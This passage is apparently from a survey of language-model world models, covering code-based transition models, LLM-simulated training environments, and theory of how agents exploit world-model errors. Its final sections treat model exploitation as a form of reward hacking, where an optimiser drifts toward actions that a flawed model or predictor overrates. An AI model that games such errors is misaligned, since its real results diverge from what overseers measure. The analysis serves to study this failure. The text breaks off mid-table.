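A highly accurate program can still lead to a poor return because a few transitions matter much more than the rest. Dainese and colleagues found that their programs often mispredicted the end of an episode. Successful endings are rare in the recordings, so mispredicting them barely lowers the accuracy, but without the final reward the planner has no goal to plan toward. In Reacher and Ant, a program with low accuracy can still lead to a good return. A predicted position that is slightly off counts as wrong, but it may be close enough for the planner to choose the better action.

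Even a perfect program doesn't guarantee success, because the planner that uses it may be too weak for the task. GPT-4 Turbo's program for MountainCar, where a car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, was 100% accurate. MountainCar has no return figure because the planner did no better than random actions, even when it used the real environment as its model.

The clearest result comes from a simplified version of Read to Fight Monsters, a grid game in which the agent must work out from a manual which item defeats which monster. With 50 calls to GPT-4 Turbo, GIF-MCTS produced a program with 100% accuracy and a return of 1. WorldCoder's search produced a program with 64% accuracy and a return of −0.06, no better than random play. Nobody had published this version of the game, so GPT-4 Turbo is unlikely to have memorised it.

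Repairing crashes contributed the most. When the researchers removed the fix move, Llama 3's average return on the discrete tasks fell from 0.83 to 0.55, and its accuracy on the continuous tasks fell from 38% to 21%. Removing the improve move lowered scores less. Many improve moves left the accuracy unchanged or lowered it, so showing a language model its error often did not produce a correction. Each comparison used one random seed.

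Dainese and colleagues also trained agents on the same ten or so episodes with conservative Q-learning, a method that learns from recordings alone. Planning with generated programs generally did better on the discrete tasks and worse on the continuous ones. In Taxi, the planner using Llama 3's program got a total reward of −354, compared with −740 for Q-learning. On a task with a walking robot, the planner got 22 and Q-learning got 278.

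### WorldCoder and optimism

*WorldCoder, a Model-Based LLM Agent* (Tang, Key and Ellis, 2024) describes the full WorldCoder system, which collects its own data instead of using existing recordings as GIF-MCTS does. The agent begins with a few random actions. GPT-4 then writes a transition function and a reward function in Python, and a script sends back any stored transitions that the code gets wrong. Once the code fits the stored transitions, a planner uses it to choose 95% of the agent's actions, and the rest are random. Whenever a new observation doesn't match the program's prediction, GPT-4 revises the program.

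Fitting the data is too weak a requirement for an agent that has never earned a reward. In DoorKey, a program that predicts zero reward everywhere agrees with everything such an agent has seen, but gives the planner no reason to go anywhere. Tang and colleagues therefore add a second requirement, which they call optimism. According to the program, some sequence of actions a₁, …, aₗ must lead from the starting state s₀ to a reward:

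T̂(sᵢ₋₁, aᵢ) = sᵢ for every i from 1 to ℓ, and R̂(sₗ₋₁, aₗ, sₗ) > 0

T̂ and R̂ are the program's transition and reward functions, and the last step must also end the episode at the goal. GPT-4 now has to propose an outcome that could earn the reward. If the instruction is to open the door with the key, it might propose touching the key. This guess is wrong, but it still brings the agent to the key, where the agent discovers that touching it earns no reward and stores a transition that rules this program out. GPT-4 then has to propose something else that fits all the data so far.

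Tang and colleagues prove that an agent that plans perfectly with such programs needs at most

D × (K + 1)

actions to reach the goal. D is the greatest distance between any two states, measured by the shortest route. K limits how often the program can be wrong. It is the size of the largest set of observations in which each one is news, meaning that some candidate program explains all the others but not that one. If D is 30 and K is 10, the agent needs at most 330 actions.

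The bound assumes that GPT-4 always finds a program that meets both requirements. It is also uninformative for unrestricted Python, because a Python program can include a special case for any single transition. Every observation could therefore provide new information, and K could be as large as the number of state–action pairs. The bound is useful only if the language model uses a much smaller range of sensible rules, and its general knowledge would have to help it do so.

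In one experiment, WorldCoder learned Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. It built a working model from its first 50 actions, while standard deep reinforcement learning needed more than a million steps to learn levels with two boxes. Although GPT-4's training data certainly included information about Sokoban, GPT-4 solved only 15% of basic levels with ReAct, a method in which the language model reasons about each action before choosing it. WorldCoder also handled a modified version with teleporters that stop working if a box blocks them. Writing the program took about 400,000 tokens, or $15 at the time, after which the agent could act without further calls to the language model. The agent could not solve levels with five or more boxes because its planner could not search far enough.

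Tang and colleagues then gave the agent five MiniGrid tasks in sequence, with DoorKey second. The agent needed new experience to move from an empty room to DoorKey, because it had to learn what keys and doors do. The third task used the same objects with a new instruction, "open the door", and the agent could follow it immediately by writing a new reward function. GPT-4's first guess at this function was wrong, and the agent struggled without the optimism check. The check sends a program back for debugging if its goal can't be reached, before the agent acts on it. When the agent had to learn each task from scratch, it solved the harder ones only with optimism.

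The largest program, more than 250 lines, models the household tasks of ALFWorld. Agents earned no reward there without the optimism requirement, but with it they typically completed the task in the first episode, after about 20 exploratory steps. They made small corrections later, learning for example that an object in a closed container has to be taken out after the container is opened, and that a cooled object is no longer hot. Tang and colleagues also gave the planner a small hand-designed reward for actions whose wording resembled the instruction, which gave the agents some help with exploration.

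### Programs for whole games

*Code World Models for General Game Playing* (Lehrach et al., 2025) applies the approach to games with written rules. According to *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang et al., 2026), a survey of text-based world models, the language model translates the rules into a Python game in the format of OpenSpiel, a library of games for research. Monte Carlo tree search then chooses the moves. The program has separate functions for the legal moves, the next state, what a player can observe, the rewards and the end of the game. The list of legal moves prevents the planner from choosing a forbidden move, which a language model playing directly might do.

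According to the survey, TheoryCoder (2025) represents the high-level structure with PDDL operators and the individual transitions with Python functions written by a language model. In DoorKey, the operators would establish that the key comes before the door, and the Python code would work out the turns and steps to reach each one. The planner then searches for a route to one nearby target at a time instead of searching every possible sequence of moves.

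These systems require the language model to write a simulator. Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, tested whether a strong language model still benefits from that requirement. He used the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that gives the player no rules, so the agent has to discover what its actions do and what counts as winning. Four versions of the same agent differed in what they had to maintain as they played:

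- a written description of the game;
- a description and a program that simulates the game;
- both of these, with regular prompts to simplify the program;
- all of the above, with a fixed program structure and a script that replays every recorded action and compares each predicted screen with the real one, cell by cell.

Scores combine the levels completed with the number of actions used, relative to first-time human players. "High" and "extra high" are settings for how long the language model reasons.

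| Language model and effort | Description | Program | Simplified program | Replay check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2 | 33.5 | 30.6 | 39.2 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7 | 44.7 | 53.1 | 53.7 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9 | 51.2 | 58.4 | 65.6 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5 | 69.7 | 73.1 | 74.8 |

The program by itself did not reliably help, and with GPT-5.5 it lowered the score. The version with the replay check scored highest every time, but sometimes by only about one point, and it used 1.8 to 3.3 times as many tokens as the written description. A stronger language model or more reasoning often made a bigger difference than the choice of version. With the later GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest setting, the written description and the replay version both completed all 183 levels, scoring 96.0 and 98.8 respectively.

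All four versions could write and run short scripts at any time, so the experiment tests whether maintaining a simulator helps, not whether code helps. Each game score also comes from a single run, and a bad run can score very low. The replay version scored 4.8 on a game where the description version scored 91 with the same language model and effort. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were released after the games became public, so their training data may have included the games. The results suggest that a strong language model can play small games by reasoning without a simulator, and that testing predictions helps more than writing them as code. The results are weaker evidence about tasks that need long searches, where a fast program has its greatest advantage.

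### Hidden state and chance

Nearly all of these tests compare one predicted state with one recorded state, which works only if the agent can see everything that affects the next state. When a DoorKey agent opens the door, it may see a wall or a goal square that no program could have predicted from the earlier observations. A correct program would then fail the test, while a program that hard-codes this room would pass.

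One solution is to represent the environment's state separately from what the agent sees. Rodionov's replay check requires a program that reconstructs the full starting state, updates it after each action and then draws the screen. Because the agent writes this program after seeing the recordings, it can include details in the starting state that only later screens revealed. The program can then reproduce the recordings, but it doesn't help an agent in a new room that has to act before it knows what is behind the door. *PatchWorld* (2026) addresses this case with programs that track what the agent can believe about the hidden state. It builds the programs from recorded episodes and repairs them whenever a recording contradicts a prediction.

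Randomness causes a similar problem. If a monster moves left 70% of the time and right 30%, the best deterministic program is wrong on 30% of those transitions. Asking the language model to correct these "errors" can only make it add special cases that memorise past moves. Dainese and colleagues assume that their environments are deterministic, but one of them is Blackjack, where the next card is random. None of their programs for Blackjack was fully accurate.

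WorldCoder normally revises its code until the code explains every stored transition, which may never happen if some transitions are random. *CASSANDRA* (2026), which presents a method for environments with randomness, therefore had to restrict WorldCoder to the deterministic variables when using it as a baseline. It could not use WorldCoder to learn the reward, because the reward was profit, which varied by chance.

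*PoE-World* (2025) combines many small programs that predict probabilities. PoE stands for "product of experts", a standard way to combine predictions by multiplying the probabilities and rescaling them to add up to 1. Suppose one program predicts that a monster tends to approach the player, and another that it can't walk through the wall on its left:

| Program | Left | Stay | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
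| Approaches the player | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Can't pass the wall | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Product, rescaled | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

Each program can stay simple because it covers only one regularity, and a language model can add a rule for a new object without rewriting the others. PoE-World writes its first programs from a demonstration of less than a minute and refines them as the agent plays. A test of such a model has to measure the probability it assigned to the recorded outcomes, since a single outcome can no longer prove the model wrong unless the model gave it zero probability.

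### Perception and untested rules

A transition program also needs variables to work on. WorldCoder receives a list of objects with names and positions, and Dainese and colleagues' programs receive numbers that the environment's documentation explains. A robot with a camera has neither. Tang and colleagues suggest adding a pretrained object detector, but then a detection error looks like a failed prediction, and the language model may change a rule that was correct. *Code World Model* (2026) avoids this problem because its code tracks the state of a virtual world and a video model turns that state into images. This approach suits invented worlds better than worlds that an agent has to observe.

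Even with perfect variables, recordings can test only the rules that come up in them. The environment's description can sometimes supply the other rules. Dainese and colleagues repeated their monster game experiment with ten recordings that all ended in failure, so the data never included the reward for winning. GPT-4 Turbo's program still predicted that reward correctly in test games that the player won, because the description mentioned it.

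When the description leaves something out, the agent has to try things, and its goal determines what it tries. WorldCoder's optimism leads the agent to test rules that might bring it closer to a reward. The DoorKey program that ignores colour already predicts a route to the goal, and the route works, so the agent has no reason to try a key of the wrong colour. The omission remains in the code until the agent enters a room with a second key, where the planner may choose the wrong key because it is nearer.

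## Training agents inside an environment simulated by a language model

An agent can use a transition function to plan each action, but it can also practise in a simulated environment and later act without it. Richard Sutton described this way of learning in 1991 in an architecture called Dyna. After every real step, a Dyna agent learns from the result, stores it in a model of the environment, and then takes several simulated steps in that model. It learns from real and simulated steps by the same rule, usually Q-learning:

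Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here α is the learning rate, and the maximum covers all actions a′ in the next state. Suppose a DoorKey agent with all its Q-values at zero reaches the goal in 20 steps. Only the last step earns a reward, so the real episode changes only that step's Q-value. Without simulated practice, the agent would have to repeat the route 19 more times before the reward affected its first move. With a model, it can replay the other 19 steps in reverse order and update all of them after one success.

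Dyna's model contains only what the agent has already experienced, whereas a language model can simulate situations the agent has never met and invent new tasks. In most of the systems below, the language model also supplies the reward, so the agent may get no real feedback during training. Errors in the transition and reward functions can then support each other. For example, the language model might simulate a shop accepting an incomplete order and then count the task as a success.

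Only a test in the real environment would expose such a mistake. But a good result there doesn't prove the simulator was accurate, because an agent can also improve through more varied tasks or more helpful feedback.

### Practice in simulated grid worlds

*Foundation Models as World Models* (Sasso, Conserva and Jeurissen, 2025) compares two uses of a language model in grid worlds described as text. In the first, the language model chose the actions itself. In the second, it simulated the grid world, and a conventional reinforcement learning agent trained in the simulation before acting in the real grid world.

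When every action had a predictable effect, the language models acted well as long as the prompt stated the goal clearly. When outcomes were partly random, all the models tested struggled with every prompt. They also simulated the randomness poorly, but agents that had practised in their simulations still needed far fewer steps in the real environment than agents that started from scratch. Presumably the agents learned the basics in simulation, and training in the real environment corrected what the simulation got wrong.

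### DreamGym

In the other systems, the agent is a language model that operates websites, tools or a text-based household. Real websites are slow to run in large numbers and hard to reset, and an agent sometimes can't undo an action such as a deletion. In *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) replaced real websites with a simulator called DreamGym.

The system uses an "experience model", a version of Llama 3.1 8B that the researchers fine-tuned on real trajectories. At each turn, the model receives the task, the episode so far and the agent's action. It reasons in writing about what the action would do, then outputs the next state and a reward, which is 1 when the agent completes the task and 0 otherwise. A state is a short list of the elements on a page, without the underlying web code, so there is less to predict. A replay buffer starts with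 real trajectories and gains simulated ones during training. Before each prediction, the system retrieves the most similar examples from the buffer and adds them to the prompt.

The experience model also writes new tasks, which are variations on tasks that the agent solves only some of the time. The reason lies in how these agents learn. Besides PPO, Chen and colleagues used GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), in which the agent attempts the same task several times. Each attempt i gets an advantage, which measures how its reward compares with the others:

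advantageᵢ = (rᵢ − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

Training makes the actions in above-average attempts more likely. If two of eight attempts succeed, each success has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure −0.58. If all eight fail, the rewards are identical and the agent learns nothing from them. This happens in 66% of groups when the agent solves a task 5% of the time. When it solves a task half the time, all eight attempts have the same result in fewer than 1% of groups. DreamGym therefore favours tasks whose rewards vary the most. For rewards of 0 and 1, the variance is p(1 − p), where p is the success rate, so it is highest when p = 0.5.

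Chen and colleagues trained three small open language models and tested them in the actual WebShop, ALFWorld and WebArena-Lite environments. WebArena-Lite is a set of 165 tasks on working copies of websites. The table averages the three models' success rates, and all the reinforcement learning in it was done with GRPO.

| Training | Real transitions reported | WebShop | ALFWorld | WebArena-Lite |
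|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating real trajectories | 20,000 | 33.3% | 67.2% | 6.3% |
| Real environment | 80,000 | 64.4% | 72.0% | 6.5% |
| DreamGym only | 0 | 63.8% | 66.5% | 11.7% |
| DreamGym, then real environment | 5,000 | 72.5% | 74.4% | 11.6% |

Training in DreamGym alone almost matched real training on WebShop. On ALFWorld, it fell more than five points short and did no better than imitating real trajectories. Adding a short period of real training gave the best averages in both environments. Across GRPO and PPO, this combination beat real training alone in nine of 12 comparisons on WebShop and ALFWorld.

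The zero in the table excludes the real trajectories used to train the simulator, which DreamGym calls an experience model. There were 3,600 for WebShop, 5,200 for ALFWorld and 4,800 for WebArena. At about ten steps each, that is 36,000 to 52,000 real transitions. DreamGym's advantage is that it can reuse existing recordings, including those of other agents. It may also need fewer transitions, since the WebShop success rate was still above 50% with 10,000.

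DreamGym's WebArena result needs more caution. One passage gives success rates above 30%, but the results table shows 9.1% to 14.5%. Agents trained in DreamGym beat those trained in the real environment by an average of about nine tasks out of 165. The real-environment agents were also at a disadvantage, because the researchers could run only four servers, some attempts failed to execute, and the benchmark's checker misjudged some tasks. The lead is therefore better evidence that real websites are hard to run for training than that DreamGym simulates them accurately.

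When Chen and colleagues removed the task generator, success fell from 13.3% to 7.3% on WebArena and from 63.9% to 57.3% on WebShop. The smallest agent trained on the real sites also reached 7.3% on WebArena. Removing the simulator's written reasoning instead lowered success to 7.3% on WebArena and 55.8% on WebShop. Both the choice of tasks and the quality of the predictions seem to matter. However, the agents trained in the real environment had no generated tasks, so comparing them with the agents trained in simulation can't show whether simulation has any advantage beyond providing those tasks.

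The paper includes a bound on how much a policy's return can differ between the two environments:

|J(π) − Ĵ(π)| ≤ ε_R ÷ (1 − γ) + 2γR_max ε_P ÷ (1 − γ)²

J and Ĵ are the expected returns of policy π in the real and simulated environments, and R_max is the largest possible reward. ε_R is the simulator's largest reward error for any state and action, and ε_P is its largest error in the probabilities of what happens next. Chen and colleagues conclude that a simulator needs accurate rewards and consistent transitions but does not have to copy the environment exactly. The bound is very loose, though, so the experiments are much better evidence. With γ = 0.99, R_max = 1, perfect rewards and an ε_P of only 0.01, the bound allows a gap of 198 between J and Ĵ, although no return can exceed 100.

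### Choosing tasks without simulating their results

GenEnv, from Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *GenEnv*, shows how far task selection can go by itself. Its "environment simulator" is a language model that writes tasks, together with a reference answer or a way to check one. It doesn't predict next states. After the agent has attempted a batch of tasks, the task writer earns

R = exp(−β(p̂ − 0.5)²)

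where p̂ is the agent's success rate on the batch and β sets how quickly the reward falls away from the target of 50%. Both models start as Qwen2.5-7B and train in turn. As the agent improves, its success rate on familiar tasks rises above 50%, so the writer earns more by making them harder. The agent's success rate on generated tasks began at 14% and then stayed between 40% and 60% for most of the training.

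The agent's average score on five benchmarks rose from 33.0 to 53.6. Its largest gain was on ALFWorld, from 14.2% to 54.5%. Guo and colleagues scored single steps there, so these figures aren't comparable with DreamGym's scores for whole tasks. The gains also include the effect of ordinary training on the original tasks.

In a fairer comparison, GenEnv did 12.3% better than a version whose task writer produced new tasks in every round but received no training. It also scored slightly higher on a validation set, 0.458 to 0.438, than an agent trained on a fixed collection of tasks from the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, even though that collection was about 3.3 times the size of the original training set. GenEnv doesn't simulate dynamics, so accurate dynamics can't explain these differences.

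### When simulated training beat the real environment

*Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (Li, Inan and colleagues, 2025) uses OpenAI's o4-mini as a simulator without fine-tuning it. In this system, called Simia, o4-mini receives descriptions of the available tools, the format of their responses, one example trajectory and the episode so far. It then writes the environment's response to each of the agent's actions. At the end of the episode, it gives a reward of 1 if it judges that the agent succeeded and 0 otherwise.

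One test used OfficeBench, where agents work with documents, spreadsheets, calendars and email. The agent, a version of Qwen2.5-7B, first learned by imitating simulated trajectories. It then trained by reinforcement learning on one-application tasks, either in Simia or in the real OfficeBench software. The researchers tested it on tasks requiring two or three applications.

| Training after imitation | Two applications | Three applications |
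|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | 27.3% |
| Real environment | 60.8% | 28.6% |
| Simulated environment | 64.7% | 34.5% |

Li and colleagues suggest that the simulator gave more helpful feedback than the real software. In their one case study, the real software returned a fixed, brief error message when the agent tried to schedule an event. The simulator explained the problem, for example that the event overlapped with a lunch break, and the agent corrected its plan. If this is right, the simulator was better for learning partly because it was less faithful to the real software. The agent found successful actions sooner and could still use them without the explanations.

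The evidence for this explanation is thin. The percentages fit test sets of about 51 and 55 tasks. If those sizes are right, training in the simulator beat training on the real software by two tasks on the first set and about three on the second. The two versions may also have judged success differently, since o4-mini set the reward in the simulation. Adding similar explanations to the real software's error messages would test this directly.

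Imitation contributed far more than reinforcement learning. Starting from 76 recordings of single-application tasks, Li and colleagues had language models write 30,000 new training samples, including the agent's actions and the software's responses. Training Qwen2.5-7B to imitate these samples raised its average on the two test sets from 19.2% to 42.6%, while training on the 76 originals raised it only to 25.9%. Simulated and real training sets of the same size gave similar results on OfficeBench, so the advantage of simulation came mostly from having more examples, though the agent may also have learned skills from the stronger models that wrote them.

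*LLMs as Scalable, General-Purpose Simulators For Evolving Digital Agent Training* (Wang, Yin et al., 2025) applies the same idea to website and phone screens. Its simulator first summarises what the next screen should show, then drafts the contents in plain language, then converts the draft into a structured list with each item's position. Ordinary code handles predictable actions such as scrolling. A second language model, the teacher, explores the simulated screens without a fixed instruction, then writes an instruction that fits what it did, which turns the exploration into a training example.

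The agents learned by imitating these examples, not by reinforcement learning. On two benchmarks for websites and Android phones, they matched or beat open agents trained on real interfaces. They also did better than agents trained on examples the same procedure had collected in the real test environments, and coped better with altered interfaces. Both results fit Wang and colleagues' expectation that variety would be a main benefit. A simulator can invent a new layout each time, even one that no actual site quite resembles, whereas a real website shows every agent the same layout.

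### Simulator quality in Qwen-AgentWorld

*Qwen-AgentWorld* tests whether the quality of a simulator matters, or only the variety of environments it provides. All the figures come from the developer, the Qwen Team. The tasks imitated those of OpenClaw, an open-source platform for assistants that handle email, calendars, files and code. The researchers took starting states and user requests from a small pool of real recordings, then varied both to create 4,000 simulated environments. A written list of conditions for each task determined the reward. The agent was a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters.

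| Simulator | Claw-Eval | QwenClawBench |
|---|---|---|
| None (agent before training) | 65.4 | 47.9 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus, a general-purpose model | 66.7 | 47.8 |
| Qwen-AgentWorld, 397B | 69.7 | 55.0 |

Training with Qwen-AgentWorld raised the scores by 4.3 and 7.1 points, while training with the general-purpose model, which is worse at predicting next states, raised them only slightly. Assuming both versions used the same tasks and amount of training, the difference must come from the simulators' responses. This is the clearest sign in these studies that better simulation produces better agents.

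Training with a good simulator did not always improve agents on its own. In a second experiment, agents practised using software tools such as databases and file systems. Training with Qwen-AgentWorld without control instructions lowered the score on the Tool Decathlon benchmark from 32.4 to 31.5 and raised the score on MCPMark from 21.5 to 24.6. The researchers then added control instructions, which told the simulator to return occasional errors, split results over several pages or hold back information. With these instructions, the scores reached 36.1 on Tool Decathlon and 33.8 on MCPMark.

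The instructions made the practice harder, but they also specified details such as the state the tools had to be in after a successful attempt. The gain could come from better-chosen difficulties, more accurate responses, or both. The Qwen Team attributes the failure without instructions to responses based on too little information.

According to the Qwen Team, simulated training also becomes less effective when the simulator lacks a detailed description of the starting state. If an agent asks for the files in a folder and the prompt doesn't list them, the simulator has to invent some, and its later outputs may be inconsistent with them. Somebody has to prepare these descriptions, often from recordings of real environments, so the method still depends on access to the kind of environment it replaces.

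### Fictional search results against a live search engine

For web search, the Qwen Team avoided the need for real facts by building 1,000 fictional worlds, each around a database of 300 to 500 rows of invented but consistent information. Agents had to search for facts that existed only in these worlds, so they could not answer from memory. They were also less likely to mistake simulated facts for real ones.

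The test was WideSearch, in which an agent gathers information from the real web and fills in a table. The score, item-level F1, combines the share of the agent's entries that are correct with the share of required entries it found. Training in the fictional worlds raised the 35-billion-parameter agent's score from 34.0% to 50.3%, compared with 45.6% for an agent trained on a live search engine.

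The researchers instructed the simulator to write search summaries that "tease information without fully answering", so the agent had to open the pages to get the rest. Over training, it went from opening about 2.5 pages per task to 4. The agent trained with the live search engine often found enough in the summaries and went down to about 1.5. Because the simulated summaries were deliberately less informative than real ones, the simulator-trained agent's lead of 4.7 points can't come from greater accuracy in the simulation. That agent learned to open more pages, a useful habit that the real search engine did not require often enough.

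It is also unclear whether the comparison was fair. It covers the first 60 training steps of both runs, but equal steps don't imply equal budgets. In the simulated run, the tasks were specially constructed, a 397-billion-parameter model wrote every result, and the agent opened more pages per attempt. The live run used paid, real searches instead. A fair comparison would fix the total cost, or at least use equally difficult tasks. Sixty steps also don't show which agent would be ahead after longer training.

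In another experiment, the team trained the same starting model to predict single responses from an environment, with no searches or multi-step tasks. Its WideSearch score rose from 33.4% to 46.2%, which suggests that 45.6% was not hard to reach. Its success rate on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, rose from 33.3% to 39.6%, and it improved on five other benchmarks.

The agent in this experiment had no simulator to practise in, so it may have benefited from knowing more about how environments respond. The predictions in its reasoning on the command-line tasks were right 78.3% of the time, up from 69.9%. But extra reinforcement learning of another kind might also have improved its general reasoning, so the higher accuracy doesn't prove that better predictions caused the gains.

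### Rewards for research ideas

Simulation is most attractive when a single real attempt costs a great deal. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, trained a language model to propose changes to the way other language models are built and trained. To test one proposal properly, they have to train a model with the change and measure its loss, or prediction error, on new text. The real reward would be

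g = b − ℓ

where b is the loss with the original settings and ℓ is the loss with the proposed change. They estimate that rewarding 25,600 proposals this way could take about 1.15 million hours on graphics processors and cost more than $16 million.

Their system, LM2LM, has GPT-6 Sol predict the gain g instead, with records of real experiments in its prompt. The proposer, Qwen3.8-27B, is rewarded with these predicted gains during training. Some of the predictions also go into later prompts as if they were past results, so the predictor supplies part of the state too. At three points during training, the researchers ran the new proposals that the predictor rated highest and added the measured results to the predictor's records, bringing the total to 200 real experiments, including 100 from before training.

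They tested the proposals with real training runs on tasks the proposer had not seen. For ordinary language models, which generate one token at a time, the table gives the average reduction in loss, in thousandths of a bit per byte of text.

| Proposer | Average improvement |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B before training | −7.9 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 6.5 |
| GPT-6 Sol with 300 real records | 6.2 |
| LM2LM, records never updated (200 real runs) | 14.8 |
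| LM2LM, updated with randomly chosen proposals (200 real runs) | 10.8 |
| LM2LM, updated with top-rated proposals (200 real runs) | 17.1 |

The trained proposer did better than the model that supplied its rewards, although 39% of its proposals still made the result worse. Collecting the experimental data and predictions cost about $40,000, compared with $60,000 for the 300 records given to GPT-6 Sol. Keeping the records fixed still produced most of the gain. Random updates did worse than no updates. Lin and colleagues attribute this to missed errors and misleading records, but differences between training runs may also have contributed.

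The choice of real experiments mattered more as training continued. With only the original 100 records, the predictor at first picked the better of two proposals 72% of the time. By step 128, its accuracy had fallen to 37%, worse than guessing, because the proposer had moved towards ideas that the predictor overrated. One of these was a change to the training of NanoChat, a small language model. The predictor expected the change to help, but it made the real model worse. Its share of the proposals for training NanoChat rose from 30% to 79% by step 64. In the version with top-rated updates, a real test showed that the change was harmful at the first update, and the share fell to 8%.

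## How agents exploit errors in a transition model

The proposer that Lin and colleagues trained drifted towards a harmful change because the predictor overrated it. Any agent that plans or trains in a world model can fail this way, since it favours whatever the model scores highly, even when the score is wrong. Researchers call this model exploitation.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* defines it in the same way as reward hacking, with transition functions in place of reward functions. Let T be the real transition function and T̂ the world model. The model is exploitable on a set of policies if the set contains two policies, π and π′, for which

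J_T(π) > J_T(π′) and J_T̂(π′) > J_T̂(π)

The real environment ranks π higher, and the model ranks π′ higher. Suppose that a DoorKey program leaves out the rule that unlocking requires the key. With 100 steps allowed and γ = 0.99, an agent that goes straight to the door reaches the simulated goal in 15 steps, and one that fetches the key first needs 25:

| Policy | Return in the program | Return in DoorKey |
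|---|---|---|
| Go straight to the door | 0.75 | 0 |
| Fetch the key first | 0.61 | 0.61 |

A planner that trusts the program picks the policy that never opens the real door.

### Why almost every imperfect model is exploitable

Like the theorem on reward hacking, the main theorem in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* applies to any set of policies that includes all the small variations of some policy. On such a set, a model can avoid being exploited only if ranking the policies by return gives exactly the same order in the model as in the real environment, or if every policy has the same return in one of the two.

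This is because small changes to any policy's action probabilities can raise or lower its return. If the change that raises the predicted return fastest differs from the one that raises the real return fastest, some small change raises one return and lowers the other. The policies before and after that change are the two in the definition.

Such reversals occur among nearly optimal policies as well as bad ones that no trained agent would follow. Each return is a ratio of polynomials in the action probabilities, and two such functions that rank policies identically in one small region must do so everywhere. A model with any ranking error therefore has one among the policies within, say, 0.001 of the best real return. But that error can lower the agent's real return by at most 0.001, so the theorem doesn't show that exploitation does much harm.

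The same proof covers reward functions and gives Skalse and colleagues' theorem as a special case. Their proof method doesn't carry over to transition functions, because a return is a weighted sum of rewards, whereas a wrong transition also changes which states come later. Every case of model exploitation corresponds to a case of reward hacking, because some wrong reward function would reverse the ranking of the same two policies in the real environment. The converse is false. If rewards and policies depend only on the action, a wrong reward function can mislead an agent but a wrong transition function can't, because the state affects neither what the agent does nor what reward it gets.

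Any finite set of policies allows a safe training reward, but this guarantee does not extend to transition functions. No model could be exploited in the counterexample, though, because its three policies rank in the same order under every possible transition function. Nobody has yet found a general condition that makes a model safe on a finite set of policies.

### The safe horizon

A more practical version of the definition ignores small reversals. It counts a reversal only if π outperforms π′ by more than ε in the real environment and π′ outperforms π by more than ε in the model.

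The model's error, δ, is the largest total variation distance between the real and predicted next-state probabilities over all state–action pairs. This distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. If a monster moves left 70% of the time and right 30%, and the model predicts 60% and 40%, the distance is 0.1. The distance is 1 if the real and predicted distributions have no possible next state in common.

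For rewards between 0 and 1, *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that no reversal larger than ε can occur as long as 1 ÷ (1 − γ) is no greater than

H(ε, δ) = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] ÷ 2

The effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is roughly the number of future steps that matter to the agent. H is the safe horizon. At ε = 1, the formula simplifies to 1 + 1/√δ.

| Largest error δ | Safe horizon at ε = 1 | Safe horizon at ε = 0.1 |
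|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 101 steps | 32 steps |
| 0.01 | 11 steps | 3.7 steps |
| 0.1 | 4.2 steps | 1.6 steps |
| 1 | 2 steps | 1.1 steps |

With δ = 0.01, the guarantee at ε = 1 covers discount factors up to about 0.91. The usual γ of 0.99 gives an effective horizon of 100 steps, and the same guarantee then requires a δ of about 0.0001. A tolerance of 1 is also loose, since it equals the largest reward for a single step. In a task like DoorKey, where no return exceeds 1, it would permit any reversal.

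Programs do especially badly by this measure. A deterministic program gives a single next state a probability of 1. If it is wrong about one action in one state of a deterministic environment, the real and predicted distributions there do not overlap, so δ is 1 and the safe horizon falls to 1 + ε. The guarantee depends on the worst prediction, while tests on recorded transitions measure average accuracy. The DoorKey program without the key rule could therefore reproduce 99.9% of recorded transitions and still have a safe horizon of two steps at ε = 1.

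Without further assumptions, no better guarantee is possible. In the worst case, an agent receives a reward of 1 per step while it stays in one state. One action keeps it there, and the other has a probability δ of moving it permanently to a state that gives no reward. The model swaps the effects of the two actions, so the agent always takes the risky one. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, its return falls from 100 to about 50.

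Few models will have their errors exactly where they would do the most damage. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* compares the guarantee with actual reversals in a three-state task with γ = 0.9, for policies that use the same action probabilities in every state. One model had a δ of 0.81 and a largest reversal of 0.66, where the guarantee allowed up to 8.79. Another had a δ of 0.64 and a largest reversal of 4.35, where the guarantee allowed up to 8.52. A third model, which mixed 30% random movement into the real probabilities, had a δ of 0.14 and still ranked every policy correctly.

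These examples are too few and too artificial to show what is typical, but they show that δ is a poor predictor of harm. Harm depends more on where the errors are and which actions they favour. An agent passes over a good action that the model underrates and seeks out a bad action that the model overrates.

### Plans that work only inside the model

In *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how much language models overrate plans in Diplomacy, a seven-player board game. Players write their orders in secret, and the rules then resolve them all at once, so an agent has to predict what its opponents will do as well as how the rules work.

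The researchers fine-tuned two Qwen3 models on 20,000 examples from human games and also prompted two larger models, GPT-6-Luna and GPT-6-Sol. Each model predicted the next board from the current board and either every player's orders or only the agent's. The fine-tuned Qwen3-8B predicted 65.1% of boards perfectly when given every player's orders and 20.8% when given only the agent's.

To test plans, they used DipNet, an existing program that imitates human players, to choose the agent's orders for ten phases of play from 500 starting boards. A game counted as a success if the agent finished with at least as many supply centres (the territories players compete for) as it started with. DipNet succeeded in 65.0% of games when it played directly in the game engine, which applies the real rules. The researchers then had it play inside each language model and replayed the same orders in the engine,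 where the opponents responded to the real board.

| Language model | All orders known: in the model | All orders known: replayed | Agent's orders only: in the model | Agent's orders only: replayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
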